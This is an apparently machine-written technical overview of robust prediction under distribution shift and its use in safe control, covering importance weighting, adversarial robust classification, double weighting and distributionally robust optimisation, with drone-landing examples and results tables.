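# Robust prediction under distribution shift, and its use in safe control and decision-making

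## What distribution shift is, and why it endangers a controller

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of the data used to fit a predictor (the training distribution) and that of the data it receives in use (the target distribution). Standard machine learning assumes that the two are the same, which makes the error on held-out test data a fair estimate of the error in use. When the assumption fails, a low test error no longer guarantees a low error in use, and a machine that acts on the predictions may act on large errors. Research on robust prediction develops methods that keep errors small, or at least known, under distribution shift, and research on safe control develops ways to act on imperfect predictions without causing harm. Applications that combine the two include drones, robot arms, driverless cars, power grids and medicine.

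Suppose engineers fit a model of a drone's aerodynamics to slow flights well above the ground, and the drone must now land fast. Near the ground, the airflow from the rotors interacts with the surface, which increases lift and reduces drag. Pilots call this the ground effect, and the model was fitted without data on it. Collecting some landing data narrows the gap without closing it. For *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018), an expert pilot flew a drone at heights from 1.5 m down to 5 cm to collect data on the ground effect. The data covered vertical speeds up to 1 m/s, so they did not include descents at 1 to 2 m/s.

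### Three kinds of shift

A predictor takes an input x and predicts an output y. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and output, p(y | x), stays the same. In label shift, the distribution of outputs, p(y), changes while the distribution of inputs for each output, p(x | y), stays the same. In concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates each with a delivery drone. Covariate shift occurs when the drone flies at night with a vision model trained only on daytime images. Label shift occurs when its pedestrian detector is used in a country with more pedestrians. Concept shift occurs when its actuators wear out, making the old model of its motion dangerously inaccurate.

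Terms for types of shift are not used consistently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) counts every change in p(y | x) as concept or "semantic" shift, including the arrival of a new class, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats. It does not treat label shift separately. Under its definition, most label shift would be concept shift, because changing p(y) while p(x | y) stays fixed generally changes p(y | x) too.

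The kind of shift also depends on the model's inputs. If they include height above the ground, the fast landing is covariate shift, because the physics stay the same and the drone only visits new states. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019) frames it this way. If the inputs omit height, the same speed and motor command produce a different force near the ground than they did higher up. The landing is then concept shift, which reweighting the old data cannot correct.

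### A straight line outside its range

Covariate shift can cause large errors even though the law to be learned never changes. Suppose the truth is y = x², the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the predictor is a straight line. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the training data (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM), gives the line x − 1/6. Its mean squared error on the training distribution is 1/180, so its root-mean-square error is about 0.07. At x = 2 the line predicts 1.83 but the truth is 4, an error of about 2.2, or roughly thirty times the root-mean-square error in training.

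More training data from [0, 1] would not help, because x − 1/6 is already the best line there. A test on held-out inputs from [0, 1] would not reveal the problem either. The error arises because the model class is too simple for the true function and the inputs lie outside the range of the data. A parabola would have extrapolated perfectly, but nobody can be sure from noisy data on [0, 1] alone that the true function continues as a parabola.

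### Distances between distributions

The distance between a target distribution P and a training distribution Q depends on the measure. Most measures use the density ratio p(x)/q(x), which is how many times as likely an input x is under P as under Q. The last two columns below compare uniform training inputs on [0, 1] with uniform target inputs elsewhere.

| Distance | Definition | Intuition | Target on [1, 2] | Target on [10, 11] |
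|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | largest value of \|P(B) − Q(B)\| over all events B | the biggest disagreement about the probability of any one event | 1 | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | average under P of log(p/q) | how surprising target data are to someone who expects training data | infinite | infinite |
| f-divergences | average under Q of f(p/q), for a convex function f with f(1) = 0 | a family of penalties on density ratios that stray from 1; it includes both measures above | the maximum for that f | the maximum for that f |
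| Wasserstein distance | least average distance over which probability must move to turn Q into P | the work of shovelling one heap of sand into the shape of the other | 1 | 10 |

The first three measures register only overlap, so they give the same value for any two ranges that don't overlap, however far apart they are. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart they are, but it requires a sensible notion of distance between inputs, which is easy to define for speeds and hard for images. The KL divergence is practical because engineers can minimise it from samples by maximising the likelihood of what they observed. It also limits total variation, which is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

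### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known statement of when a predictor can survive a shift. It concerns yes-or-no classification. For every model h in a chosen class H,

target error of h ≤ training error of h + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

Here d is a distance tailored to the class H. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on target inputs and how often they disagree on training inputs. It ignores differences between the distributions that don't change how often any two models in H disagree, so it never exceeds twice the total variation. The term λ is the lowest sum of training error and target error that any model in H achieves, and the model that achieves it is the ideal joint model h*.

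The proof adds up the errors in three steps to get the bound. On target data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. They disagree on target data at most ½ d more often than on training data. On training data, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it also works for root-mean-square error. *Domain Adaptation*, which builds on Ben-David's earlier work, developed such bounds for a wide family of losses. In the straight-line example, let the target inputs be uniform on [1, 2]. The ideal joint line is 2x − 2/3, with an error of about 0.30 on each interval, so λ is about 0.60. The lines x − 1/6 and 2x − 2/3 differ by 0.75 more on the target interval than on the training interval. Adding these two terms to the training error of 0.07 gives a bound of 1.42, most of which the training error does not reflect.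 The true target error is 1.16.

Two of the three terms can be measured. The training error is available directly. To estimate the distance, Ben-David and colleagues pool unlabelled inputs from both distributions and train a classifier to tell which distribution each input came from. The worse the classifier does, the closer the distributions are. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable in general, so they approximate it. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) gives this difficulty and the restriction to two classes as reasons to prefer other distances.

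The third term, λ, cannot be computed in practice because it depends on the error of h* on target data. Measuring that error requires target outputs, which are missing when a predictor enters a new setting. Concept shift enters the bound through λ. If the same input calls for different answers in training and in use, no single model does well on both, and λ is large however similar the inputs look. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) states the usual practice, which is to assume that λ is low whenever adaptation is possible. Most of the bounds tabulated in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) contain a term that similarly cannot be estimated.

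*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) compares h with the true labelling rules instead of with h*, which replaces λ with the error that one distribution's true rule would make on the other. That error is zero under pure covariate shift, but confirming that a shift is purely covariate also requires target outputs. Learning without target outputs therefore requires some assumption about the target, and even strong assumptions may not be enough. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) cites proofs that such learning can remain impossible under strong assumptions.

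### From a prediction to an action

These bounds do not account for how a controller's actions affect the target distribution. A few terms from control theory make this effect precise. The state of a machine is the set of quantities that, together with the commands it receives, determines its motion. For a drone, these are position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state, the command and a random disturbance. A policy, or controller, maps the state to a command. Under feedback, or closed-loop control, the controller measures the state at every step and adjusts its command, so its actions affect the later states to which it must respond. The tracking error is the distance between the planned and actual trajectories.

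The safe set is the set of states the machine must stay in. For a car it may be the lane, and for a landing drone it may exclude touching down above a certain speed. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety: the system always stays within its limits, stays within them with a stated probability, or is only penalized in its objective for breaking them. The paper also splits the dynamics into a part known beforehand and an unknown part, the residual dynamics, which a model must learn from data. For the landing drone, the residual dynamics are mainly the ground effect.

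One prediction error can lead to larger ones, because it changes the model's next inputs. The learned model predicts the extra force on the drone, and the controller subtracts that prediction from the thrust it commands, so any error in the prediction acts as an unplanned force. That force changes the drone's speed and height, which the model uses for its next prediction. A drone that sinks faster than planned may thus enter a range of speeds with less training data, where the next prediction is worse. An accurate estimate of uncertainty could limit these errors by making the controller more cautious, but the estimate usually comes from the same training data, so it may also be unreliable at those speeds. Sinha and colleagues note that image classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs.

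A model with a small average error on the training distribution can still have large errors on the states a drone visits. Suppose the average error is 0.01, and a fast landing stays within a region that holds 1% of the training data. The error could be 1 throughout that region. The average error on the target distribution can exceed the training average by a factor as large as the greatest ratio of target density to training density. If the drone reaches states with no training data, that factor is infinite.

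Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this costs a controller. They considered a policy computed from a learned model and compared it with any other policy. If the computation itself is exact, the excess in expected total cost is at most

½ (c₁ + c₂) · H · ε, with H = γC/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the model's average error under the training distribution, and c₁ and c₂ are the largest ratios, one for each policy, between the density of the states and actions the policy produces and their density in the training data. C is the range of the cost per step, and γ, which is below 1, discounts later costs. With γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, H is 9,900 and the largest possible total cost is 100. An average error of 0.001 then allows an excess cost of about 10 when both ratios are 1, and of 99 when both are 10, so in the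 second case the bound guarantees almost nothing. Ross and Bagnell constructed cases that reach the bound exactly.

They add a reason to expect bad cases in practice. Where data are scarce, a model may badly underestimate the cost of some states. An optimiser searching for low-cost trajectories will then select those states because their predicted cost is low.

Errors also accumulate over time. If the dynamics enlarge any deviation by 10% per step and the model adds an error e at each step, the forecast is off by about 57e after twenty steps. A feedback controller that halves the deviation at each step keeps it below 2e indefinitely, but only if e bounds the model's error at every state along the way. For this reason, Shi and colleagues' stability proof for their landing controller assumes a limit on the model's largest error over the whole operating range, not its average error.

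In experiments, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found that a model's one-step prediction accuracy did not always correlate with the performance of the controller built on it (*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*). A model that is accurate overall can still be too coarse near the states that matter, and some tasks can be done well enough with a model that is poor overall. A survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports the same pattern across later work. A model that fits only the states the policy visits may be acceptable for a fixed task, but *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that it is no longer acceptable once the environment changes.

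Average error also hides whether errors occur together and how serious their consequences are. A driverless car's training data cover many trips in different weather, but a single trip usually has only one kind of weather, so errors caused by fog occur together on the same trip and do not cancel out. Sinha and colleagues observe that a drone is less likely to crash if it overlooks a distant bird than if it overlooks a nearby tree, even when the two errors count equally in the average.

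### Four responses

Engineers can respond to a possible shift in four ways, and many systems combine them. The first is to train robustly, by choosing a model or controller that performs acceptably under every condition in a set fixed beforehand. Classical robust control does this for disturbances of known maximum size and then leaves the controller unchanged. The set is hard to choose because it must be large enough to include the shift that occurs, but making it too large forces overly cautious behaviour everywhere.

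Designers can adapt the model or controller to data that arrive during operation. Adaptive control has long done this for systems whose equations are known except for a few parameters. Brunke and colleagues warn that it tends to overfit the latest observations and that the estimated parameters may not converge to their true values. Adaptation also takes time, and little time is available during a fast landing.

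They can widen the stated uncertainty and make the controller account for it, for example by planning a path whose whole band of possible trajectories stays within the safe set. The band must be wide enough to cover the shifted conditions, but if it is very wide, there may be no permissible path.

The system can instead hand over to a fallback, such as a simpler controller, a stop or a human. A robot must still do something when a monitor flags its predictor as unreliable, and the fallback can also be hazardous. For example, a drone may reasonably land at once if its vision seems unreliable, but landing on a busy road would be dangerous.

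## Correcting for a change in the inputs

Under covariate shift, the training data show the right outputs for each input but contain the inputs in the wrong proportions. Engineers can therefore fit a predictor for the target distribution without any target outputs if they have some target inputs. The standard method, importance weighting, corrects the proportions by counting some training examples more than others. A later alternative does not reweight the data, but makes predictions less confident where training data are rare.

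### Importance weighting

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed multiplying the loss on each training example by the density ratio w(x) = p_target(x)/p_train(x). Let L(x) be the expected loss at input x. The average of the weighted loss over the training distribution is then

∫ p_train(x) · [p_target(x)/p_train(x)] · L(x) dx = ∫ p_target(x) · L(x) dx,

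which is the average loss on the target distribution. The weighted average over a training sample is thus an unbiased estimate of the target loss. The derivation needs L(x) to be the same in training and in use, which holds if p(y | x) stays fixed. It also needs p_train(x) to be positive wherever p_target(x) is.

Suppose again that the truth is y = x², the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the predictor is a straight line. This time the target inputs also lie in [0, 1] but are concentrated near 1, with density 2x, so the weight is 2x. Weighted training gives the line 1.2x − 0.3 instead of x − 1/6, and the mean squared error on the target distribution falls from 1/180 to 1/300. However, the fit gets worse for inputs near 0, and at x = 0 the error grows from 0.17 to 0.3.

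A parabola would fit perfectly with or without weights. Shimodaira showed that if the model class contains the true relation, unweighted maximum likelihood is the best choice for large samples. Tian (2024) explains why in *Lecture 3*. The true parameters have the lowest expected loss at every input, so they also have the lowest average loss over any distribution of inputs. Weighting helps when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, but here it only adds noise.

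### Estimating the density ratio

Engineers rarely know the density ratio, so most methods estimate it directly. Kernel mean matching, for example, searches for weights that make the weighted average of the training inputs' features equal to the average of the target inputs' features. Another approach is to estimate the two densities separately and divide, but density estimation is hard, and *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* warns that this approach tends to perform poorly.

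Another direct method uses a classifier like the one with which Ben-David and colleagues estimated the distance between distributions. Pool equal numbers of training and target inputs, and train a classifier to output the probability c(x) that x came from the target set. The best possible classifier outputs

c(x) = p_target(x) / [p_target(x) + p_train(x)], so that c(x)/[1 − c(x)] = w(x).

An input that the classifier assigns to the target set with probability c(x) = 0.9 gets a weight of 9. The method is fragile for inputs much more common in the target set, because a small error in c(x) becomes a large error in the weight. A probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, and 0.99 gives 99.

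### The cost in variance

Suppose one region of the input space holds 5% of the training distribution and 50% of the target distribution. Of 1,000 training samples, 50 fall in this region and each carries weight 0.5/0.05, or 10. The other 950 each carry weight 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so the 50 samples carry half the total weight in the estimate.

The effective sample size measures the loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would give an average with the same variance. If the individual losses all have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² · Σw²/(Σw)², so the effective sample size is

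n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (50 · 10² + 950 · 0.53²) ≈ 190.

The standard error is about 2.3 times as large as it would be with 1,000 samples from the target distribution. For larger shifts, the variance may be infinite. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same mean, the average squared weight is infinite when the target variance is at least twice the training variance. Liu and Ziebart (2017) note in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* that the known finite-sample guarantees for importance weighting require this average to be finite, and that in practice it often isn't.

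Shifts in irrelevant inputs also increase the variance. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, analyzed a model in which only one of many inputs affects the output. Each input is uniform on [0, 1] in training, and its target density is 1 + τ(2x − 1). Every irrelevant input with tilt τ multiplies the leading term of the excess error by 1 + τ²/3, so ten such inputs with τ = 0.9 make that term about eleven times as large. They propose learning a small set of features that keeps all the information the inputs contain about the output, and estimating the density ratio for those features only. The new weight is the average of the old weights over all inputs that share the same features, which removes the irrelevant variation.

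A simpler remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces variance but introduces bias. In the example with 1,000 samples, taking square roots raises the effective sample size from 190 to about 720, but gives the rare region 19% of the total weight instead of the correct 50%. *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (Li, Lam and Prusty, 2020) instead combines weighting with a regression estimate, which has less variance than weighting alone but is biased when training data are limited.

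No choice of weights helps where there are no training data. If the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the target inputs are uniform on [0, 2], the density ratio is ½ at every training input, and this constant weight leaves the fitted line at x − 1/6. The weighted training loss is 0.003, but the mean squared error on the target distribution is 0.67. The effective sample size does not reveal the problem, because equal weights make it equal to the full sample size. The problem can be detected from the average weight, which is ½ instead of 1 because half of the target distribution lies outside the range of the training data.

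### Why weights can fade in large networks

Weights change a fit only if the model must trade errors on some examples against errors on others. A large network that fits all its training data faces no such trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had vanished for most weightings. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label. The figure was similar, at 78%, for networks that differed only in their random starting point. A language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases behaved the same way.

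*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains formally why the weights can lose their effect during training. The usual classification loss on a correctly classified example is roughly e^(−m), where the margin m measures how far the example lies on the right side of the decision boundary. Multiplying this loss by a weight w gives w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)), which is the same as reducing the margin by ln w, or about 2.3 for a weight of 10. Once the network classifies every example correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up all margins without limit, so a fixed reduction of 2.3 stops mattering. For linear classifiers, the boundary converges to the one that maximises the smallest margin, whatever the weights.

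Anything that stops the margins from growing preserves some of the effect of weighting. Byrd and Lipton found that some of it remained with L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, but not with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They objected that the strength of the correction then depends on the amount of regularisation, which has no obvious connection to the shift. Stopping training early has the same drawback. Removing examples of one class changed the final predictions, unlike giving them less weight.

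In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Wang, Chatterji and colleagues traced the problem to the exponential tail of the loss and replaced it with a polynomial one, such as 1/m, where m is the margin. An example with weight 10 then needs a margin ten times as large as an unweighted one to reach the same loss, and this ratio stays the same as the margins grow. On image data with unbalanced classes or misleading correlations, the weighted polynomial loss beat the usual weighted loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. They derived theoretical support for using the cube of the density ratio as the weight, which is a much stronger correction than the ratio itself.

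Most of these experiments weighted whole classes, as one would for label shift. The argument about margins applies to any fixed weights, but there is less direct evidence on covariate shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on CIFAR-10, found that weighting made little difference to accuracy under covariate shift, possibly because the constructed datasets were poorly suited to testing this.

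Jiao and colleagues report gains on all six of their datasets. On one synthetic dataset, an unweighted predictor built on learned features reached 85% accuracy. Weights estimated from the original inputs lowered this to 82%, while weights estimated from the learned features raised it to 91%. The advantage did not carry over to networks that started from features pretrained on a large image collection. Good features improved accuracy more than weights did on a set of office images from four sources, where ordinary training with pretrained features beat the weighted method on three of the four targets, for example by 96% to 86%.

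### Playing against the worst outputs

Importance weighting relies on the model class to extrapolate from a few heavily weighted points, which can make its predictions overconfident. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (Liu and Ziebart, 2014) instead treats prediction as a game. The predictor chooses output probabilities P(y | x) to minimise its loss on the target inputs. An adversary then chooses the true conditional distribution Q(y | x) to maximise that loss, but Q must reproduce the training data's averages c of a vector of features Φ(x, y), such as the product of each input with the output.

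The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual output. *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to numerical outputs. Liu and colleagues measure the predictor's loss relative to a cautious baseline P₀(y | x), such as a wide Gaussian. For classification, P₀ can give every class the same probability.

Under this loss, the predictor's best reply to any Q is Q itself. The game therefore reduces to finding the distribution P that stays closest to the baseline on target inputs while matching the statistics on training inputs:

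minimise ∫ p_target(x) ∫ P(y | x) log[P(y | x)/P₀(y | x)] dy dx,
subject to ∫ p_train(x) ∫ P(y | x) Φ(x, y) dy dx = c.

Introduce a vector of multipliers θ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to P(y | x) to zero. This gives

p_target(x) · log[P(y | x)/P₀(y | x)] = p_train(x) · θᵀΦ(x, y) + a term that does not depend on y.

Dividing by p_target(x) and taking the exponential yields the solution:

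P(y | x) ∝ P₀(y | x) · exp[(p_train(x)/p_target(x)) · θᵀΦ(x, y)].

The ratio is the inverse of the importance weight. Where there are no training data, the ratio is zero, so the exponential equals 1 and the prediction is exactly P₀. Outputs there don't affect the training statistics, so the adversary can choose them freely and the baseline is the safest prediction. Where training data are plentiful, the ratio is large and the prediction can be confident.

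In regression with a Gaussian baseline of variance σ₀² and quadratic features, the prediction is also Gaussian, with variance 1/(1/σ₀² + 2rθ_y), where r is the ratio p_train/p_target and θ_y is the multiplier for the squared output. With σ₀ = 1 and θ_y = 50, the standard deviation is 0.10 at r = 1, 0.71 at r = 0.01 and 1 at r = 0. As r falls to 0, the mean moves from the fitted value to the baseline's mean. Liu and colleagues use the standard deviation to judge which drone landings are safe to attempt.

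Fitting θ requires only the training samples, because the gradient is the difference between the observed statistics and those that the predictor implies on the training inputs. The density ratio must still be known or estimated, and an error in it now makes the predictor overconfident or underconfident. Liu and colleagues' bound on the squared target error is also proportional to the largest ratio of target density to training density, so it is looser when the shift is large.

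### The two methods on one example

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 samples lie in a rare region that makes up half of the target distribution. Assume also that 900 of the 1,000 outputs are positive and that the sample frequencies are exact. To keep the comparison simple, the weighted model must give every input the same probability of a positive output, and the adversary must match only the overall 90% share of positive outputs. The robust solution then predicts a 92% chance of a positive output in the common region and 53% in the rare one. The table gives the average target loss in bits; a 50:50 guess has a loss of 1 bit.

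| Positive outputs among the 50 rare samples | Weighted prediction | Weighted loss | Robust prediction (common, rare) | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 0.30 | 92%, 53% | 0.70 |
| 30 | 76% | 0.80 | 92%, 53% | 0.70 |
| 0 | 47% | 1.00 | 92%, 53% | 0.70 |

The weighted model does much better if the two regions are similar and worse if they differ. The robust loss stays constant because it depends on the true outputs only through the statistic that the adversary had to match. It also equals the average entropy of the robust predictions, so the predictor's uncertainty estimates are correct on average. The two methods would make identical predictions if both could use the share of positive outputs in each region separately.

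Liu and Ziebart found a similar pattern on four public datasets, with 50 randomly biased training samples from each. The robust classifier beat the 50:50 guess on all four. Unweighted and weighted logistic regression did significantly worse than that guess on three. On the fourth, a set of nursery-school applications, their extrapolations happened to hold, and both methods beat the robust classifier.

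The robust method's main weakness is excessive caution. With many inputs, almost all the target data may lie where training data are rare, and the predictions become nearly uniform. Using more statistics restricts the adversary, which makes the predictions more confident. In a synthetic example in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017), adding second- and third-order features to first-order ones reduced the target loss from 0.74 to 0.53.

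The designer can also assume that the statistics hold beyond the training distribution. Liu and Ziebart (2017) reweight them to an intermediate distribution between training and target. Setting it to the training distribution gives the robust method, and setting it to the target distribution gives importance weighting. In their illustration with noisy data, the loss fell as the intermediate distribution widened, then rose at full importance weighting.

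### Weighting both samples

Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, combine the two ideas by capping the weights on training samples and lowering the confidence on target inputs to compensate. For a cap C, the weights are

β(x) = min(p_target(x)/p_train(x), C) for training samples,
α(x) = min(C · p_train(x)/p_target(x), 1) for target inputs.

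The weights α and β satisfy α(x) · p_target(x) = β(x) · p_train(x) at every x, so the β-weighted training average of any statistic is an unbiased estimate of its α-weighted target average. This holds even if each distribution covers regions that the other does not. The estimate omits target inputs without training data, where α is zero and the prediction is uniform.

In the running example, capping the weights at 5 halves the weight of the 50 rare samples and sets α to 0.5 in their region. This raises the effective sample size from 190 to about 370. The paper's worst-case error bound depends on the largest weight, and halving that weight has the same effect on the bound as having four times as many samples.

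Segovia-Martín and colleagues compared their method with five others in 21 scenarios, and it had the lowest classification error, or tied for the lowest, in 17. The margins were mostly small, except on newsgroup posts whose training and test sets came from different periods. On those, its error was 11% to 22%, compared with 34% to 43% for the other methods. The methods set their regularisation by different rules, which may explain part of the gap.

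### If the relation itself changes

All these methods assume that p(y | x) is the same in training and in use. If it is not, importance weighting converges to the loss the predictor would have on the new inputs under the old relation, and more training data do not remove the error. The robust method loses its guarantee because the true relation may lie outside the set the adversary could choose from, and its most confident predictions can then be its worst. If the share of positive outputs in the example's common region changed from 92% to 8%, the robust predictor's loss would be about 2.2 bits instead of the stated 0.70.

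Leaving out inputs can also break the assumption, as it does for the drone model without height. Jiao and colleagues' method can have the same problem if its learned features discard information about the output. Inputs with the same features but different outputs may then occur in different proportions in training and in use, which changes the relation between features and outputs. Jiao and colleagues' general error bound includes a separate term for this mismatch.

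If a drone with a worn propeller flies at the same heights and speeds as in training, every density ratio equals 1. Importance weighting then leaves the model unchanged, and the robust method's predictions have the same uncertainty as they would with a new propeller.

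## Training against the worst distribution in a set

Importance weighting requires some inputs from the target distribution. Before a system goes into use, engineers may have none and know only roughly how far conditions could drift. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) works with that weaker knowledge. Engineers fix an ambiguity set U of joint distributions of inputs and outputs, then choose the model parameters θ by solving

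minimise over θ the maximum over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where ℓ is the loss on one example and E_Q is the average under Q. If U contains the target distribution, the expected loss in use cannot exceed this maximum. ERM is the special case in which U contains only the training distribution. Control engineers solve problems of the same form in which the adversary picks the dynamics.

Suppose 90% of a drone's training flights were in calm air and 10% in gusts. Model X has a loss of 0.05 in calm air and 0.60 in gusts, and model Y has losses of 0.10 and 0.25. Their average losses are 0.105 and 0.115, so ERM selects X. If the target distribution could be any mixture of the two conditions, the worst-case losses are 0.60 and 0.25, so DRO selects Y. Y's average loss is 0.01 higher than X's if the mixture doesn't change, but it is lower than X's when gusts make up more than 12.5% of flights.

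### Three ambiguity sets and their dual forms

The inner maximum is over infinitely many distributions, so trying them all is impossible. Duality replaces the maximum with an expression that involves only the training data.

An f-divergence ball contains every distribution whose divergence from the training distribution is at most ρ. Within it, the adversary can only reweight the training examples, using the density ratio w of Q to the training distribution as the weight. For the KL divergence, the weights must average 1 and satisfy E[w log w] ≤ ρ. Attaching a multiplier τ to this limit and setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives weights proportional to exp(ℓ/τ). Substituting them back yields

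max E_Q[ℓ] = min over τ > 0 of { τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)] + τρ },

which gradient descent can minimise over θ and τ together. Assume that every flight in the example has exactly the loss of its group. With ρ = 0.51, the adversary raises the share of gusty flights from 10% to 50%, and the worst-case losses are 0.325 for X and 0.175 for Y. The method agrees with ERM only for radii below about 0.003.

A related set caps every weight at 1/α. The worst case is then the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses, called the conditional value at risk. Its dual form is the minimum over β of β + E[max(0, ℓ − β)]/α, where losses below the threshold β add nothing to the expectation.

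DRO with an f-divergence ball reweights single examples, and in classification it often returns the same classifier as ERM, an earlier result restated in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026). If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the adversary moves weight from correct examples to mistakes, wherever they occur. The worst-case error then rises with the average error, so the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-case error. If the losses of X and Y were error rates, this method would never choose Y over X, at any radius.

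A Wasserstein ball of radius r lets the adversary move examples, provided that the average distance moved is at most r. Write z for a training example and z′ for the place to which the adversary moves it. With a multiplier λ on the distance, the dual form is

max E_Q[ℓ] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + E[max over z′ of (ℓ(z′) − λ|z′ − z|)] }.

Suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving an example by a distance d changes its loss by at most Ld. At λ = L, no move gains more than it costs, so the inner maximum is just ℓ(z). Therefore

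max E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E[ℓ] + rL.

For a linear model with absolute error |y − θx|, where the adversary moves only the inputs, the bound is exact and L = |θ|. DRO then minimises the average error plus r|θ|. With θ = 2 and r = 0.1, the extra term is 0.2. Statisticians add the same kind of penalty on large coefficients to prevent overfitting, so training for robustness often also regularises the model.

The Lipschitz condition is essential. Under squared error, which is not Lipschitz, the adversary can use its whole allowance r by moving a share r/D of the data a distance D. The loss on those examples grows like D², so the average loss grows like rD, which has no limit as D increases. If instead no input may move farther than r, the worst case is finite. Hanselle and colleagues derive the resulting penalty for linear regression, which for small r is the product of 2r, the size of the coefficients, and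 the average absolute residual.

A Wasserstein ball can cover concept shift, which importance weighting cannot correct, because the adversary can move outputs as well as inputs. If a worn propeller changes the force on the drone by at most 0.1 N in every state, the target distribution lies within Wasserstein distance 0.1 of the old one, and the mean absolute error of any force model rises by at most 0.1 N.

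Group DRO uses prior knowledge of which parts of the data may become more common. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of known groups, such as calm and gusty flights. A mixture's expected loss is linear in the groups' shares, so it is highest when the mixture consists of a single group, and the objective reduces to the highest average loss of any group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gave an efficient training algorithm for this objective, which keeps a weight for each group. At each step, the algorithm draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a gradient step scaled by the group's weight. This adds less than 5% to the training time.

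Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex in the parameters, importance weighting with some fixed weights gives the same model as group DRO. The equivalence can fail when the loss is not convex. In their non-convex example with two data points, DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0.

### Group DRO on neural networks

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the right answer. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. CelebA contains 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. MultiNLI contains 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the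 task is to determine whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually accompany contradictions, and only 1,521 pairs combine such a word with a second sentence that follows from the first.

They fine-tuned standard pretrained networks. With the usual settings, networks trained with ERM classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group, but their test accuracy on the worst group was 60% on Waterbirds, 41% on CelebA and 66% on MultiNLI. Group DRO did better on Waterbirds, at 77%, but no better on CelebA and less than one point better on MultiNLI. Once a network fits every example, the training loss is near zero in all groups, so the adversary has no worse group to emphasise. Importance weights lose their effect on large networks for a similar reason.

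The researchers remedied this by stopping the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. For the two image datasets, they raised the L2 penalty to 1,000 or 10,000 times its default. For MultiNLI, where a larger penalty did not help, they stopped training early. Regularisation alone did not help ERM, which lost accuracy on the rare groups by fitting the common ones. The next table shows test accuracy with regularisation tuned for each method. Upweighting means drawing examples from every group equally often.

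| Dataset | ERM: average, worst group | Upweighting: average, worst group | Group DRO: average, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0%, 63.7% | 95.1%, 88.0% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9%, 47.8% | 92.9%, 83.3% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8%, 66.4% | 81.2%, 64.8% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

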